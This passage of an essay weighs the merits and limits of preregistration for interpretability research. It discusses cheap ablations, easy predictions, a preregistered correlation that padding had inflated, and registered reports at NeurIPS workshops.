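Researchers can depart from a preregistration if they report the change, so Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) call it "a plan, not a prison" in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*. Many researchers worry that it slows exploration, and one member of their panel, Miriah Meyer, argued that it fits poorly with design work, where the goal itself develops along the way. The goal often develops this way in early interpretability work too. Someone who doesn't yet know whether to study heads, features or whole layers has nothing useful to register, and forcing them to invent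 a hypothesis would only produce a bad one. Once they have a specific claim, preregistration slows exploration much less, because they can explore the development prompts as freely as before.

The economist John Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because people can try many versions and report one. This is a good argument for some safeguard, but the low cost also makes it easy to run the experiment before registering it. When an ablation is this cheap, asking someone else to repeat it on new prompts may be more useful than a better timestamp. Publishing the code makes repeating it easier, though Vaccaro doubts busy reviewers would do so.

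Preregistration can also reward easy predictions, such as the sign-error study's forecast that Llama's average contribution would be above zero, and a timestamp does not prevent this. Researchers can register a range instead of a direction, and state how often a random head or a simple formula would satisfy the prediction. Lu made a forecast that could clearly fail, predicting that a technique from physics would allow 55% to 75% of certain weights to be set to zero with little harm to the model. The result was 5.4%, no better than with a random rotation of the weights.

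The most serious objection is that a registration can make a weak design look rigorous. Besançon and colleagues acknowledge that people can preregister flawed research, and Hofman and colleagues worry that readers will treat registration as a sign of quality. For example, one preregistered check in Lu's study passed with a correlation of 0.52 between two measurements, but one of those measurements was wrong. Lu later found that, on average, 84% of the text positions behind it were padding with no content. Without the padding, the correlation was 0.05.

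Registered reports address this more directly, because reviewers judge the plan before the experiment and can ask for a better control or a harder prediction. Reviewers might also have asked Lu how the analysis handled padding. Two workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried this format in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues think it is harder to implement than ordinary preregistration, because someone has to find qualified reviewers for every plan.
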